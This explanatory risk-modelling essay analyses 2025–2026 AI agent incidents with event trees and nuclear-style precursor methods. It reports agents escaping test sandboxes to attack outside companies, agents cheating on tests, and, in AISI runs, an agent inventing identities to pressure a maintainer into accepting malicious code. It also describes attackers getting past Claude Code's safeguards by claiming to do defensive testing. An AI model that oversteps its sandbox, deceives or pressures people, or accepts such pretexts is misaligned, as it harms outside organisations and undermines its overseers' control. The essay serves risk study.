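A risk model needs both the number of contractor mistakes, which gives the frequency of the initiating event, and the number of organisations attacked, which is part of the damage. Suppose a contractor makes such a mistake in one year out of five, and each mistake exposes all four of its customers. A modeller who looks at each customer's record separately will correctly expect a total of 0.8 exposures a year. But if she also treats the customers as independent, she will calculate a one in 625 chance that all four are exposed in the same year, when the true chance is one in five.

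Changing contractors would not have prevented all the incidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from OpenAI's own test environment, although ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* linked all the incidents known at the time to Irregular. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident on its own systems.

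### An event tree from 122 test runs

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking evaluation with seven models in July 2026. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' classifiers, which block dangerous activity. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. The maintainer refused. An event tree for the evaluation has the following branches:

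| Branch | What happened |
|---|---|
| Does the agent stay within the exercise? | Yes in 112 runs, no in 10 |
| Does live monitoring stop the agent? | No, because AISI had none designed for this |
| Does someone outside stop the attack? | In the worst case, yes: the maintainer rejected the code |
| Does real harm follow? | AISI found none |

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July, and staff stopped the runs within an hour.

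The first branch has a failure rate of 10 in 122, or 8.2 per cent, but this figure depends heavily on the mix of models. The failures occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21 per cent), one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, and none of the other five models' 44. A different mix could have given any rate from zero to 21 per cent. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

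Even for Mythos 5, the rate doesn't carry over to deployed systems. The public versions of these models have the classifiers that AISI switched off, and most customers don't ask for difficult hacking. AISI had not told the agents how they could use the internet, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the exercise appear to have no legitimate solution. In a separate test after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce its models' tendency to attack the test infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

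Nobody has shown that the same reduction applies to AISI's rate, but if it did, the rate would fall to about 0.08 per cent, which would still mean 820 unsanctioned runs in every million attempts at similar tasks. How much harm those runs did would depend on the later branches, where the evidence is weakest. A single refusal is not enough to tell whether maintainers catch nine in ten malicious submissions or only half. AISI thought the margin was narrow in several cases because it depended on people being vigilant.

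### How nuclear regulators use near misses

Nuclear regulators can estimate accident frequency from events that stopped short of an accident. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme that reviews equipment failures and other problems at American plants. For each event, analysts enter what failed into the plant's event tree and calculate the chance that the remaining barriers would have failed too. An event with at least a one in a million chance of leading to core damage counts as a precursor. Adding up these chances and dividing by the reactor-years in the record gives a rough accident frequency.

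The cooled vessel from the first section shows why this helps with missing causes. Suppose 100 identical vessels run for ten years, and their owners report every initiating event.

| Event in the record | Number in 1,000 vessel-years | Chance that the barriers fail | Expected bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump breakdown | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Outage | 10 | 1 in 10 | 1.0 |
| Sabotage | 1 | 1 in 2 | 0.5 |
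| Total | 111 | | 1.6 |

Dividing 1.6 by 1,000 gives 0.0016 bursts a year, which is the true rate. The analyst could get this result even if no vessel burst, which has a one in five chance of happening in that time. She also doesn't have to think of outages or sabotage in advance, because they are in the record. With only 100 vessel-years, the record would probably contain ten breakdowns, one outage and no sabotage. The estimate would then be 0.0011, which is too low but still eleven times the figure for breakdowns alone.

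OpenAI's incidents in May and June were precursors in this sense. Agents had already escaped to the internet and taken over an internal service, and the main barrier left between them and an outside company was that company's own security. In a personal post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and suggested that it might be the last one.

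The method is harder to apply to AI than to reactors because AI agents, unlike pumps, can learn from near misses. OpenAI had trained its research agents while the first message board existed, which may have taught them to look for a new one after staff closed it. If so, the early events made the later one more likely, and an average over the whole record would understate the danger by July.

### What AI incident reports lack

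The nuclear method needs a count of how long the plants ran, and most AI incident reports have no equivalent. The Record noted that Irregular used terms such as "several" and "a handful" without giving the number of incidents. AISI and Anthropic did publish the number of runs they reviewed, but their rates are not comparable. Anthropic counted only runs in which a model broke into an organisation's systems, and found six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times higher, but it also includes failed attempts. Anthropic's total also covers many different exercises, and the useful denominator would be the runs in which the connection was open.

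Analysts also need to know what failed. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes the security company Manifold's list of 59 incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. Only 24 per cent of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause, and 12 per cent with the exact model and version. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Manifold sells security for AI systems, so it benefits if these figures alarm customers, but others can easily check which details are missing.

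Incidents are also discovered unevenly. Anthropic found its three cases because another company's disclosure prompted a search, so a rise in reported incidents after July 2026 may partly reflect more searching. Reporting rules do little to fix this, since even the EU Code calls for information on near misses only as part of a report on a serious incident.

METR has called for independent investigations into root causes. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. These investigations would help most in estimating the chance that the remaining barriers fail, which outsiders can't estimate from a company's summary. They would not count the runs in which nothing went wrong, so developers would have to publish that number separately.

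### Attacks with people behind them

The clearest case of misuse predates these incidents. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations. People chose the targets, and the agent carried out most of the operation. The attackers got past its safety training partly by telling it that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic detected the campaign and closed the accounts, but only after the group had broken into a few of the organisations.

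Later cases look similar. In November 2026 attackers breached an unclassified system that US intelligence agencies use to analyse public information. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), citing the news site Nextgov, says they are thought to have used an AI-driven attack framework called ARTEX. The following month, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reported that the AI company Perplexity had blocked an autonomous agent seeking its cloud credentials, and that related attacks had obtained credentials at two other companies.

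The Perplexity attack was probably misuse, and a year earlier an analyst would have classed it that way without hesitation. Victims can no longer assume that an attack is misuse. When Hugging Face announced its break-in, nobody outside OpenAI could have known that the attackers were AI agents trying to cheat on a test.

The table sorts the cases by what started them.

| Case | Initiating event | Class |
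|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | People directed an agent at chosen targets | Misuse |
| ARTEX and Perplexity | People probably set agents to attack | Probably misuse |
| Hugging Face | Agents broke out of their sandboxes | The AI model's own choice |
| AISI's runs | Agents used permitted internet access to attack outsiders | The AI model's own choice, in a permissive test environment |
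| Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta models at Irregular | A contractor's test was open to the internet | Supplier error |
| Gemini at Irregular | A model attacked real companies during a contractor's test | Probably supplier error |
| Medicare statistics service | Agents in training or evaluation reached a real service | Faulty test environment or the AI model's own choice |

The line between the last few classes is disputable. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. This view is convenient for the company, but it is supported by the fact that closing the connection would have prevented all three incidents. By contrast, OpenAI restricted its software service after the events of early July, and the agents found another way through. AISI's faulty prompts don't fully explain its incident either, because agents also went outside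 the exercise in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly.

### Which risk models had these causes on their lists

Of the risk models published before July 2026, none had all three main causes clearly on its list.

| Risk model | Misuse | AI acting on its own | Supplier error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-PATH | Only if it leads to a superintelligence | Only after a takeoff | Only through a catch-all branch |
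| Carlsmith's six premises | No | Only after deployment, with a small allowance for other cases | No |
| PRA for AI | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| SaferAI's cyber models | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic's February 2026 report | Only for chemical and biological weapons | Partly | No |

ASI-PATH and Carlsmith's premises concern far larger disasters, so omitting an attack on a software company is not in itself a flaw. The Hugging Face case still fits poorly with Carlsmith's list, because the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, and Carlsmith made only a small allowance for all escapes before deployment.

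One of SaferAI's nine scenarios is espionage by a top state unit, though the target is a weapons maker. SaferAI estimated that AI would reduce the damage in that scenario. The 2025 campaign is weak evidence against that estimate. It can't show how much damage AI added, but at least one state-backed group apparently found an agent useful enough to give it most of the work. The SaferAI models also count only attempts by human attackers, so they exclude an attack on a company by 700 agents that nobody asked to attack it.

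Anthropic's February report came closer to the summer's events, since it covered harmful actions by models inside the company. But the most general protection it offered was evidence that the models had no dangerous goals of their own. That evidence gives little protection against a model that does harm while pursuing its assigned task. In the runs at Irregular, the models were trying to finish the exercise they had been given, and Anthropic saw no sign of dangerous goals.

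PRA for AI does best in the table, partly because its categories are broad. An assessor could file the Hugging Face attack under misalignment, autonomy or access control after it happened. Those headings are less likely to have led anyone in June 2026 to check whether a contractor's exercise was connected to the internet.

One reason may be that risk modellers usually treat testing as a source of evidence or as a safeguard. PRA for AI and SaferAI use test results to estimate probabilities, and Anthropic relies on them to judge its models' goals. But in most of the 2026 cases, the test itself exposed outsiders to danger. Similarly, the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant was started by a worker checking for air leaks.
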